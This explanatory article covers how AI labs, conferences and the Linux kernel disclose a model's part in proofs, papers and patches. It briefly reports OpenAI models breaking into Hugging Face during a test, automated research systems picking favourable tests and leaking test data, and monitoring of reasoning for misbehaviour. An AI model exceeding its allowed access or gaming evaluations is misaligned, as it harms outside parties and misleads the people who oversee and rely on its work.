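# How AI labs disclose the part their models play in papers, code and releases, and what they withhold

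## What can be disclosed about an AI model's part in a piece of work

AI models now write proofs, research papers and software that companies, academics and volunteer programmers publish under their own names. The publisher decides how much to tell readers about the model's part in the work, and practice varies a good deal, even within one company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, which *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". (An internal model is one that a lab uses but has not released to the public.) On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts, but *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* refers only to an "internal frontier model", without naming it.

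OpenAI's October release was more secretive than its August one in some respects, but more open about the model's failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that it had put about 4,000 problems to the model and was claiming full or partial solutions to 372. In August OpenAI had given no count of failures, an omission that the programmer Willison (2026) remarked on at the time. A lab's openness about a model therefore can't be measured on a single scale, because the lab can publish some facts and withhold others.

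### Four questions

A disclosure can answer four questions. Did anyone use AI on the work? Which model? For what tasks? By what process?

Whether AI was used is a yes-or-no question. In mathematics, the labs volunteer the answer because the AI is the reason for the announcement. A programmer or an academic may have an incentive to withhold it if an editor or a project's maintainer would think less of the work because AI was used.

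A full answer to the second question gives the model's name and exact version. The phrase "an internal version of Astra" includes only the name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), but the released model may not be the one that found the proofs.

A lab can disclose which tasks a model did. In mathematics, these may include any or all of finding a proof, writing it up and checking it. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that the model found the arguments, that humans and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and that the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Later in the announcement, OpenAI wrote that its staff had helped with the Lean work. The two statements are compatible, but they don't show how much of that work people did.

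A proof written in Lean makes some of this less pressing, because a proof that passes the checker is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it. But the checker cannot confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians care about. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared the two.

Process covers the most ground. It takes in:

- the prompts;
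- the configuration, which is how someone ran the model: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tools, settings, number of agents and length of run;
- the reasoning record, which is the text a model produces while working on a problem;
- the computing time or cost;
- the failed attempts;
- whatever people edited afterwards.

Readers who know only the model's name cannot tell how much effort went into a result. For one proof, OpenAI published the prompt, which instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in enough effort. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, which is a very different feat. Even a number can mislead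 if the lab is vague about what it counted. OpenAI put the August cost at roughly $2,000, which Scientific American took as the total for all ten results and Willison took as the maximum for each.

These facts appear in different places in different fields. In software, they can go in a commit trailer. Programmers record each change to a shared body of code as a "commit" with a short description, and a trailer is a labelled line at the end of that description, such as "Signed-off-by" followed by a person's name or "Assisted-by" followed by a model's. In projects that use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a contributor who adds a Signed-off-by line legally promises that they have the right to submit the code. That is harder to promise about code a model wrote, because the model may have reproduced somebody else's.

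A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. It covers the model in general, not its part in a particular proof or program, so it helps readers of that work only if they know which model was used.

### Who needs which facts

In September 2026 the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, set out what it wants labs to publish with each result. The panel drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks for the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks how the lab came to use AI on that problem and, for large batches, how many comparable problems the models failed to solve. Most of the items in the table come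 from that list, though some of the readers who need them are not mathematicians.

| Item | Who needs it most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone used AI | Reviewer | Fluent text is weaker evidence that the author understands the work |
| Model name and exact version | Someone repeating the work; someone tracing a security or legal problem | To run the same model; to find other work the same model touched |
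| Tasks the model did | Someone assigning credit; reviewer | To separate the ideas from the writing-up; to know which parts a person has checked |
| Prompts | Someone repeating the work; someone assigning credit | A prompt may contain the key idea |
| Configuration | Someone repeating the work | One agent and 64 agents can give different results |
| Reasoning record or summary | Reviewer; someone assigning credit | It may show where an idea came from |
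| Time and cost | Someone repeating the work | To judge whether they can afford to try |
| Failed attempts, and how the lab chose the problems | Reviewer | Successes alone give no success rate |
| Original output and human edits | Someone assigning credit; someone tracing a legal problem | To establish who wrote which part |

Labs and mathematicians seem closest to agreement on credit. OpenAI argued in August that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent both. AGMAI goes further and wants labs to search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if the model arrived at it independently.

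People tracing a security problem need the model's identity more urgently than most mathematicians do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what should have been an internal test. OpenAI named one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described another only as an "even more capable pre-release model". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI smuggled the announcement of Astra, its next AI model*, the outlet asked how the unnamed model was related to the one OpenAI was then about to announce, and got no reply. Without a name, or at least a consistent label, outsiders cannot connect an incident with the other things a model has done.

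If a lab keeps its model to itself, outsiders cannot repeat the work, even with perfect records of the prompts and settings. This is why AGMAI opens by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, and offers its list as guidance for a practice it does not endorse. OpenAI replied in October that it is working to release the model responsibly.

### Grounds for withholding

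Labs withhold some of these facts for four main reasons: to protect trade secrets, to avoid revealing unannounced products, to prevent rivals from training on their models' reasoning, and to avoid releasing dangerous content.

Trade secrecy is the broadest limit on disclosure. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that work on AI proofs often goes on "behind closed doors", and blamed the money now at stake. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. In March 2023, OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's size, training data or training method in its technical report, citing competition and safety. Those details concern how a lab builds a model, which is separate from what the model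 did in a given piece of work.

A lab can fairly cite competition as a reason to hold back a training method, a harness (the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions), and perhaps a prompt that engineers spent weeks refining. But competition is a poor reason to hide that a model did the work, or which passages people rewrote, since neither fact helps a competitor build anything. The case is less clear for failure counts, because rivals and customers can learn something about a model from its success rate, though OpenAI evidently decided in October that publishing one was acceptable.

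A lab may also want to choose the day on which it names a product. That justifies withholding the name and version but very little else, and only until launch. In the meantime, the lab could give the model a consistent placeholder label, so that readers could link its results without learning anything about the product. Without such a label, the AI commentator Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, had to infer from a link in the October announcement that the model was "presumably" the one behind an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Labs don't always keep product names quiet. OpenAI first officially confirmed the name Astra with the ten results of August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

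The third ground accounts for much of what labs withhold about reasoning. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it by sending a model a very large number of questions and training on the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that a rival can gain powerful abilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also argues that this is a safety problem because the copy lacks the safeguards built into the original. Reasoning records are especially valuable for distillation because they give the model in training the steps to imitate as well as the conclusion.

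OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning since September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies training on the reasoning. A few months later, the company's product chief, Kevin Weil, wrote that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and in 2026 it tightened the rules on how developers may send the encrypted text back to the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the main reason, and adds that the reasoning can contain private information, which a shared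 or leaked transcript would otherwise expose.

Users get a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw reasoning itself. The summary is shortened or rewritten, sometimes heavily. In early 2025 OpenAI described a step in which the model goes over its raw reasoning, removes unsafe content and simplifies complicated ideas. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary from the one that did the reasoning, according to *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers. A reviewer can look in a summary for the main idea and perhaps for approaches that failed, but cannot treat it as a transcript. For this reason, Leech and colleagues object to the label "reasoning traces" on the ten summaries that OpenAI published in October.

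The fear of distillation is a serious reason not to show raw reasoning to every paying customer, since Anthropic says that distillers work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the records behind ten proofs, which contain very little text by comparison, although reasoning by a lab's strongest model on very hard problems may be worth more per page than ordinary reasoning. It is no reason to hide the model's name, the cost or the number of failures. In their products, labs already treat the reasoning differently from facts about it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another developers' guide, explains that customers cannot see the reasoning but do see exactly how much of it there was, and pay for it.

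The remaining reason to withhold raw reasoning is that its content can be dangerous. It can include harmful material or reveal instructions that whoever deployed the model meant to keep private. OpenAI gives both reasons in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its openly downloadable models, and tells developers not to show the raw text to end users. Yet it gives developers that text for analysis and safety research. The danger is therefore a reason to filter what the general public sees, but not obviously a reason to refuse access to a qualified reviewer. OpenAI had a related concern in 2024. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want customers to read reasoning that had not been made presentable.

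Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a flaw in software that millions of people run. Attackers could exploit the details before a fix exists, so this is the strongest case for withholding a result. The same risk can justify withholding the prompts and the reasoning, from which a capable reader might reconstruct the flaw. It rarely justifies withholding the fact that a model found it. Whether to name the model is less clear. Attackers could learn which tool to try if the model is on public sale, but they can't make use of an internal model's name.

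## Disclosure statements in research papers

A lab can decide what to tell readers about the model when it announces a result on its own website, but when it submits a paper to a conference or journal, it has to follow the venue's rules. Most of the main venues now agree that an AI model cannot be an author, because an author has to take responsibility for the work, and that the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper. They disagree on whether those authors have to mention the model.

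### The rules in 2026

The leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, each have a different rule, and ICLR's is the strictest. For its 2027 conference, whose deadline fell in September 2026, ICLR requires a section on AI use in every paper, although it only recommends statements on ethics and reproducibility. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* splits research into tasks. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Authors must declare AI use for twelve of these tasks, including proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating artificial data, interpreting results, translating, and supplying the critical steps of a proof. ICLR only recommends a declaration for others, such as drafting text, editing for readability or finding literature. The two lists overlap in places. "Implement methods" is compulsory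 and "create or edit software code" is recommended, though in machine learning people usually implement a method by writing code.

NeurIPS (2026) expects authors to describe how they used a model to carry out their method, but only if it was "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". Editing, grammar suggestions and basic coding help need no mention. A team whose model generated the hypothesis and drafted the paper could read this rule as requiring no disclosure, since neither task is part of carrying out the method. ICML only encourages authors to explain notable uses of AI in their research. In 2023, The Decoder reported, ICML prohibited text from language models unless the paper was analysing that text as part of an experiment.

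The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has more influence than any single conference. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 21 link to, mention or quote ACM's policy. ACM lets authors create content with AI if they disclose it fully, and suggests a line in the acknowledgements saying, for example, that ChatGPT generated sections of the work. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) compared the journals' rules and found that they differ mainly in where the statement goes.

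| Venue | What authors must declare | What they may leave out | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | AI use in twelve research tasks | Editing, drafting, literature search and other "recommended" items | Its own section, plus the submission form |
| NeurIPS 2026 | AI use that is an important or unusual part of the method | Editing, grammar, basic coding help | Experimental setup |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing, though ICML encourages it | Everything | No set place |
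| ACM | Content created with AI | Minor copy-editing | Acknowledgements or main text |
| *Nature* (Springer Nature) | Substantive AI use | Minor copy-editing | Methods, or a suitable alternative |
| *Science* | Substantive AI use | Minor copy-editing | Cover letter and acknowledgements |
| ICMJE (medical journal editors) | Substantive AI use | Minor copy-editing | Cover letter, plus Methods for research uses and acknowledgements for writing |

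arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before peer review, prescribes no place for a statement. It holds authors responsible at the point of submission, and bans people from submitting if a manuscript clearly shows that they didn't check what a machine wrote, for instance because it cites papers that don't exist. The ban lasts a year, according to a headline listed in Feedbagel's *ICML Addresses AI Challenges to Peer Review Integrity and LLM Policy Violations*. (Mathematicians have drawn up disclosure rules of their own in the Leiden Declaration.)

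The conferences' usual penalty is desk rejection, or turning a paper down without review. ICLR (2025) warned authors that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use. Its 2027 policy treats a substantial falsehood or plagiarism by a model as the authors' own breach of its code of ethics. If authors breach NeurIPS's code, the conference can also revoke their paper's publication and inform their employers.

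The best-documented conference penalties in 2026 were for prohibited AI use rather than for failing to disclose it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke its rules on AI in reviews. NeurIPS (2026) allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes in its position-paper track. After running the submissions through a commercial AI-text detector, it rejected 178 of them (18.4%) and required evidence of substantial human work for another 123. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of roughly 19,500 submissions for procedural and content violations, so at most 4% of submissions were desk-rejected for hidden AI use.

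### What authors write and what readers want

In August 2026, Mohapatra and Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science compared the disclosure statements that computer scientists want with the ones they get. They first examined the policies of 65 conferences. Of these, 35 had a disclosure rule, and 29 of those rules closely followed one of four professional societies. The societies had revised their rules between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways. Mohapatra and Pruthi criticize all four for giving no specific guidance on what details a statement should contain. This seems slightly unfair to IEEE, the engineers' society, which asks authors to name the AI system and identify the parts of the manuscript it affected, according to Van-Lane and colleagues.

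In the survey, 109 researchers rated 21 tasks on a scale from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always disclose it). They rated each task three times: once with no information about human involvement, once assuming a person did most of the work and supervised the AI closely, and once assuming the AI did most of it under loose supervision. The average rating was 2.95, roughly "sometimes". Generating artificial data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, and finding relevant literature 2.46. Loose supervision raised the ratings by about half a point, and close supervision lowered them by almost as much.

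The respondents were mostly junior academics. Their average age was under 27, about half had been reviewing papers for less than a year, and only three worked in industry. They also volunteered, so they may care more about disclosure than their colleagues do.

Mohapatra and Pruthi then gathered 13,867 real statements from two conferences. ICLR 2026 supplied 12,577 of them, from 19,525 submitted papers, and EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, supplied 1,290 from 3,216 accepted papers. So 64% of the ICLR papers contained a statement and 40% of the EMNLP papers did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the statements and coded them, and its coding agreed closely with that of human annotators on a sample of 100. For each statement it recorded the tasks that the authors mentioned and which of seven details they gave:

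- the task they used AI for;
- the name of the model;
- the reason for using AI instead of some other method;
- the tasks they did not use AI for;
- how people checked or contributed to the AI's work;
- an acceptance of responsibility for the result;
- the purpose of the statement itself, such as complying with the conference's rules.

Most authors disclose using AI for editing and little else. Editing appears in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones, though readers rated it among the tasks that least need disclosure. Artificial data, which they rated as most in need of disclosure, appears in 2.1% and 2.5%. In the survey, 71% of respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility explicitly, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements do so. Nearly half of the ICLR statements list tasks for which the authors did not use AI, the detail readers wanted least.

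Some of this gap probably comes from the method. For the ICLR papers, Mohapatra and Pruthi told Gemini to look for a dedicated passage on how the authors had used AI to prepare the manuscript, and to ignore mentions of AI in the methods, experiments or results sections. A team that generated its data with a model would normally say so in the methods section, where this search would miss it. The counts also cannot show how many authors used AI for a task without disclosing it, since most may never have used it that way. The 64% also includes papers whose authors declared that they had used no AI.

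The 95 ICLR submissions with an identical three-paragraph statement are harder to explain innocently. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that shared authors did not account for the match. In the statement, the researchers say they used AI only to polish the language, not for the ideas or experiments, and accept full responsibility. An AI-text detector flagged the statement as machine-written. It covers everything that most readers wanted, but it can hardly be an accurate account of 95 separate projects.

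The statement doesn't name a model, and fewer than half of the survey's respondents wanted one named. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that this is because most researchers use one of a few commercial models with roughly equal abilities. That is a reasonable basis for leaving the name out of a paper polished with ChatGPT, but a much weaker one for a paper from a lab with a stronger model that nobody outside can use. The survey reached almost nobody at such a lab. Mohapatra and Pruthi's template includes only the details that more than half of their respondents wanted, so it has no space for the model's name. ICLR's suggested wording for 2027 is nearly identical and has no space for it either, although ICLR invites authors to give as much detail as they like. In their own disclosure statement, Mohapatra and Pruthi depart from their template by naming the tool they used, Claude Code.

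### Formats that ask for more

Several researchers have proposed fuller formats, but only one of those considered here comes with a user test. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, designed an online form that turns an author's answers into a statement. The author rates AI's role as none, low, medium or high in each of six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. Other fields cover the tools and their versions, the data the author gave them, any safeguards, and how people reviewed the output.

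Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academics to choose a paper they had worked on and write a disclosure statement for it without help. The academics then filled in a form that automatically generated a statement, and edited that statement. The researchers checked every version for six elements that publishers' policies call for.

| Element | Without help | DAISY, automatic | DAISY, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
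| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Authors' responsibility | 16% | 81% | 77% |

All participants wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. Before that first attempt, they had read a definition saying that a statement should include the tool, its version, why and where it was used, and the authors' responsibility, yet fewer than one in five gave the version. Most also left it out when they were given a field for it.

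One participant's answers show how unreliable memory can be. Without help, this person wrote that GPT-4o had assisted with grammar. After using the form, they named ChatGPT 5.2 and added that it had drafted or rewritten some text and produced or revised several figures or tables. The two accounts of the same paper seem unlikely to both be complete, and a reader who saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt it.

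Van-Lane and colleagues propose a "Model Influence Statement", which grew out of a workshop on how to cite software. It records the model's name, developer, version and licence, the base model it derives from, links to documentation, the kind of data used to train it, and estimated carbon emissions. Authors also describe the model's roles in the research and can include important prompts. They can answer "unknown" in any field, and they sign the statement even if they used no model. Van-Lane and colleagues want the statement to remain voluntary for now, and they instruct reviewers not to treat its presence or level of detail as a sign of the research's quality.

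In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) proposes a short code that an author can attach to a whole document or a single paragraph. The basic code has three parts. Form records how heavily the text was reworked, from F0 (no changes) to F4 (a new structure). Generation runs from G0 (a person wrote it) to G5 (a designed, multi-step process produced it), and Evaluation from E0 (nobody checked it) to E4 (several people or independent experts did). An extended code adds Intent, Control and Traceability, which cover why the author used AI, who directed the work, and what records survive. Xexéo gives the article itself the code F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. This means that a long conversation with an AI produced and restructured the text, the AI helped with the concepts, the author guided the process and reviewed all of the text, and part of the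 record is available.

The code records how much AI contributed to a text separately from how closely a person reviewed it, a distinction missing from statements such as "we used AI to prepare this manuscript". Its Control scale partly resembles the autonomy levels that Google DeepMind uses for mathematics. Xexéo concedes that more scales bring fatigue, inconsistency and "false precision". Authors might well disagree about whether a paragraph is F3 or F4, but nobody has tested this yet.

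*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) is about AI agents that run experiments for days with little supervision. Mo's "agent specification" is the only one of these formats that deals mainly with configuration. A paper would give the model's name and exact version, the API endpoint (the address the authors' software used to reach the model) and the date of access, the system prompt and other configuration, and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Mo also wants authors to archive all prompts and outputs, and to name the person responsible for checking each of the AI's contributions.

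### A paper written with an internal model

Suppose researchers at an AI lab use an unreleased model to propose a hypothesis, write the code for the experiments and draft the paper. They run the model on the lab's own servers and check everything themselves before submitting. The table shows how much of each disclosure format they could complete without revealing the model's name, design or training.

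| Format | What the authors could fill in | What the lab would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR's template | Everything: tasks, checks, responsibility | Nothing |
| DAISY | Activities, extent of use, human review, responsibility | Name and version of the tool |
| Model Influence Statement | The model's roles, responsibility, perhaps some prompts | Name, version, base model, documentation, training data, emissions |
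| Faceted model | Form, Generation, Evaluation, Intent, Control | Records needed for Traceability above T2 |
| Agent specification | Date of access, sampling settings, perhaps the system prompt | Name, version, endpoint |

The lab could fully comply with ICLR's template, because the template contains no questions about the model. Readers would learn that an AI had proposed the hypothesis, which they would not necessarily learn under NeurIPS's rule and might never learn under ICML's. But they would not learn that they couldn't use the AI themselves.

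In the fuller formats, an ordinary user of a commercial model can truthfully write "unknown" beside its training data. For the lab's own researchers that answer would often be false, because they either know or could ask a colleague. They need to be able to answer "withheld", preferably with a reason, but Van-Lane and colleagues describe no such option. Mo comes closest, with a statement in which authors declare what others can reproduce, what they can't, and why.

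Anonymous review can also delay disclosure. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML all hide authors' names from reviewers, and ICLR desk-rejects any paper whose text reveals who wrote it. The name of an internal model would usually identify the lab, so even a lab willing to name its model might have to wait until the paper was accepted, after the reviewers had finished their work. A confidential field in the submission form would avoid this problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a dedicated field for the tasks that authors must disclose, and it could also include the model's name.

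### Whether to ask for details that authors may not have

Van-Lane and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer because they fear that authors required to give information they can't obtain will ignore the form or make something up. An academic who uses a model over the internet may be unable to find out what its developer trained it on, or whether the developer has changed it since last month. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they reveal about their models, was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in the 2024 edition.

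Mo argues for asking anyway, because otherwise nobody can check or repeat the work. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, small changes of wording can alter the result, and companies update models without telling their users. Mo cites a study in which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined two systems that carry out research automatically. The researchers found faults such as choosing favourable tests and letting test data leak into training. A reader could easily overlook these faults in the finished paper, and detecting them required the logs and the code.

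The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Authors can supply most of what Mo asks for, since they chose the system prompt and often the sampling settings, and they know when they used the model. The hardest fields to fill are those in the Model Influence Statement about training data, base models and emissions, which would be of little use to someone trying to rerun an experiment. A venue could require the first group of details and accept "unknown" or "withheld" for the second.

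The evidence on how authors respond to demanding forms is mixed. In the DAISY test, adding a field for the version more than doubled the share of people who gave one, though Ahmetoglu and colleagues did not check whether the versions were right. The 95 identical statements, however, appeared under a rule that required very little, so a short, vague requirement evidently doesn't prevent boilerplate. That rule, ICLR's for 2026, required a description of the model's "precise role" only if the model had contributed significantly, according to wording quoted in *ICLR 2026*, a forum post that reports "mass confusion" among authors over the rule.

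Even a complete specification may not let anyone repeat the work. Van-Lane and colleagues point out that citing a model's name and version is less precise than citing archived software, because the developer can alter or withdraw the model. If the model is internal, outsiders can't even try to repeat the work. The prompts and logs would still help a reviewer spot the kinds of fault that Luo and colleagues found, so they are worth requesting from labs that will never release the model.

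### What disclosure costs authors

Authors may have reasons not to disclose AI use, however short the form is. Ahmetoglu and colleagues review several studies that support this. In one, by Reif and colleagues, people judged employees who had used AI to be less competent, less motivated and less employable than those who had got help from another person. Other researchers found that reviewers are suspicious of AI-assisted manuscripts, and that some authors who disclose AI use feel ashamed of it. But much of this evidence concerns offices and classrooms, and it may not apply to a field like machine learning, where nearly everyone uses the tools.

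Akpinar and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise, tested how people rate research abstracts that disclose different amounts of human and AI work. Abstracts written by a person and edited by an AI were rated highest for clarity, while those written entirely by AI were rated lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy.

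If that holds for whole papers, authors benefit from disclosing that an AI edited their text but are hurt by disclosing that it wrote it. Nearly all the ICLR statements mention editing, which could be because authors recognized this incentive or because editing is the most common use. An academic and experienced editor who helped design DAISY worried that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" could easily hide more substantial use.

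The people who tested DAISY did not seem troubled by fuller statements. They rated how comfortable they would be using each version in a real manuscript, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their unaided statements averaged 6.7, the automatic ones 7.2 and the edited ones 8.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. Nobody was submitting a manuscript, which may have made it easier to be frank.

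Neither Ahmetoglu and colleagues nor Mohapatra and Pruthi report whether disclosure affects a paper's chance of acceptance. ICLR makes rejected and withdrawn papers public along with accepted ones, so its records would allow a comparison. But a lower acceptance rate among papers that disclose AI use wouldn't by itself show that reviewers penalized disclosure, because researchers who write weaker papers may rely more on AI.

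A researcher who declares that a model translated the paper also reveals that English is probably not their first language, and reviewers may hold that against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such declarations during review. ICLR has instead made translation one of its twelve compulsory disclosure items, which appear in a section of the paper that reviewers can read.

Disclosure can also protect authors. Detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote, and Mohapatra and Pruthi note that an author later accused of breaking a conference's rules can point to a statement made at submission. The statement would be weak evidence on its own, since a dishonest author could write the same thing, but better than an explanation given only after the accusation.

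## The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone. In February 2026 its developers adopted a policy of asking programmers for the exact version of the model that had helped them, but not for what it had done. Most conference rules instead cover the tasks an author gave to AI and ignore the model's name. By September the kernel developers wanted only the word "LLM", and by November they had dropped the label.

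A contributor to the kernel usually emails a proposed change, or patch, to a public mailing list, where the maintainer of that part of the kernel reviews it. If the maintainer accepts the patch, its description enters the project's permanent history along with the code, including any trailers, which kernel developers call tags. A set of related patches usually comes with a cover letter, an introductory email that stays in the mailing list's archive but doesn't normally become part of the history. Much of the argument about AI was over whether a disclosure belongs in the patch description or the cover letter.

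### From proposal to policy

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk that covered a patch he had generated with an LLM. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and covers the project for the Linux news site LWN, reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025) that the maintainer who accepted the patch had not known an LLM generated it. In July, Gilbert (2025) proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code with a "Generated-by" tag, whether or not the generator was an AI, and Levin proposed reusing "Co-developed-by", an existing tag for joint work. When Levin tried this on a patch of his own, it amused the veteran maintainer Andrew Morton, and David Hildenbrand suggested "Assisted-by" instead.

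Some maintainers thought it was too early for any labels. Vlastimil Babka feared that contributors would take instructions for AI tools as official permission to use them, and assume the instructions covered everything else. Lorenzo Stoakes wanted the kernel to settle its policy first. One option was to copy QEMU, a related project that more or less bans AI-generated code. Mark Brown expected people to use AI without saying so whatever the rules were, and thought this was a reason to encourage honesty. A year later, other developers cited this undisclosed use as a reason to give up trying.

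The arguments about tags in 2025 largely recurred in 2026. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information mattered only during review, so putting it in the permanent history was "just free advertising". Konstantin Ryabitsev thought it belonged in the cover letter. But Kees Cook came to accept that a tag would help if anyone needed to find all the patches made with a particular tool. Steve Rostedt thought it could expose patterns in a tool's bugs, and Laurent Pinchart thought it could help track down copyright problems. Nobody could say exactly how much AI help should require disclosure. Levin asked whether the requirement would cover code completion, in which an editor suggests the rest of a line. Rostedt proposed that contributors should have to disclose any algorithm an AI had created for them.

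Levin had switched to "Assisted-by" by August. A draft that developers discussed in November listed "Assisted-by: AI" among its bad examples of the tag, with the comment "Too vague". In an exchange quoted by Cook (2025), Corbet replied that there was no consensus yet on what the tags should be.

The developers reached this consensus in Tokyo in December 2025 at the Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of about 30 people. That month, Levin's patch *README: add AI Coding Assistants section* wrote the agreed rules into the kernel's top-level README file, where AI tools would easily find them. Corbet pointed out that the file was meant for humans and suggested a separate page, with a line in the README directing AI tools to it. He said he would apply the new version if nobody objected, and about two weeks later reported that nobody had. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still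 has the final say over the kernel, merged the policy on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

Torvalds had not been keen on a dedicated tag and had suggested that contributors could mention AI in a patch's description, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. In January, Stoakes pushed for stronger language against "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written patches. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that Torvalds replied that documentation would never solve that problem, because the people who send slop don't label it. He wanted the policy to treat AI as a tool and stay out of the wider argument about it.

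### Why an AI may not sign off

The policy forbids AI tools to add a Signed-off-by line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the DCO's promise about the right to submit the code. Other people can question the person who made that promise, refuse their later patches or sue them, but it would be of little use to do any of this to a program. The ban is also practical because coding assistants often write patch descriptions and could easily add a sign-off by imitating earlier kernel patches, nearly all of which end with one.

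The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Levin argued, as Corbet reported in 2025, that AI doesn't send patches by itself, so there is always a person to hold responsible. Rostedt wanted the sign-off to also mean that the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Al Viro similarly said that somebody must be able to answer questions about every patch, whatever its origin.

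Kernel developers have good reason to worry about ownership. In 2003 a company called SCO began a long legal campaign over Linux code it claimed to own, and the kernel project adopted the DCO the following year. AI-generated code that reproduced copyrighted work could start another such fight. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel, tells developers to make sure AI-generated code doesn't do this. Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether a contributor had made sure, and Levin answered that this was what the sign-off was for. But Corbet noted that the submitter is probably no better able to judge than the maintainer. The sign-off settles who is responsible if the code turns out to belong to someone else, but it doesn't make that less likely.

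### What the tag recorded

The policy gave the new tag's format as "Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]", where the capitals are placeholders and the square brackets mark optional parts. Its example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse".

- AGENT_NAME is the AI tool or framework that the contributor worked with, here Claude.
- MODEL_VERSION is the specific model, here Claude 3 Opus.
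- TOOL1 and TOOL2 are specialized analysis programs, which needn't involve AI. Coccinelle finds and rewrites patterns in code, and sparse looks for certain kinds of programming mistake.

Contributors were to leave out basic tools such as compilers and text editors.

The first two parts look redundant in the example because Claude is the name of both a product and a family of models. The difference is clearer in a patch by Hellström tagged "Assisted-by: GitHub Copilot:claude-sonnet-4.6", where the program comes from GitHub and the model from Anthropic.

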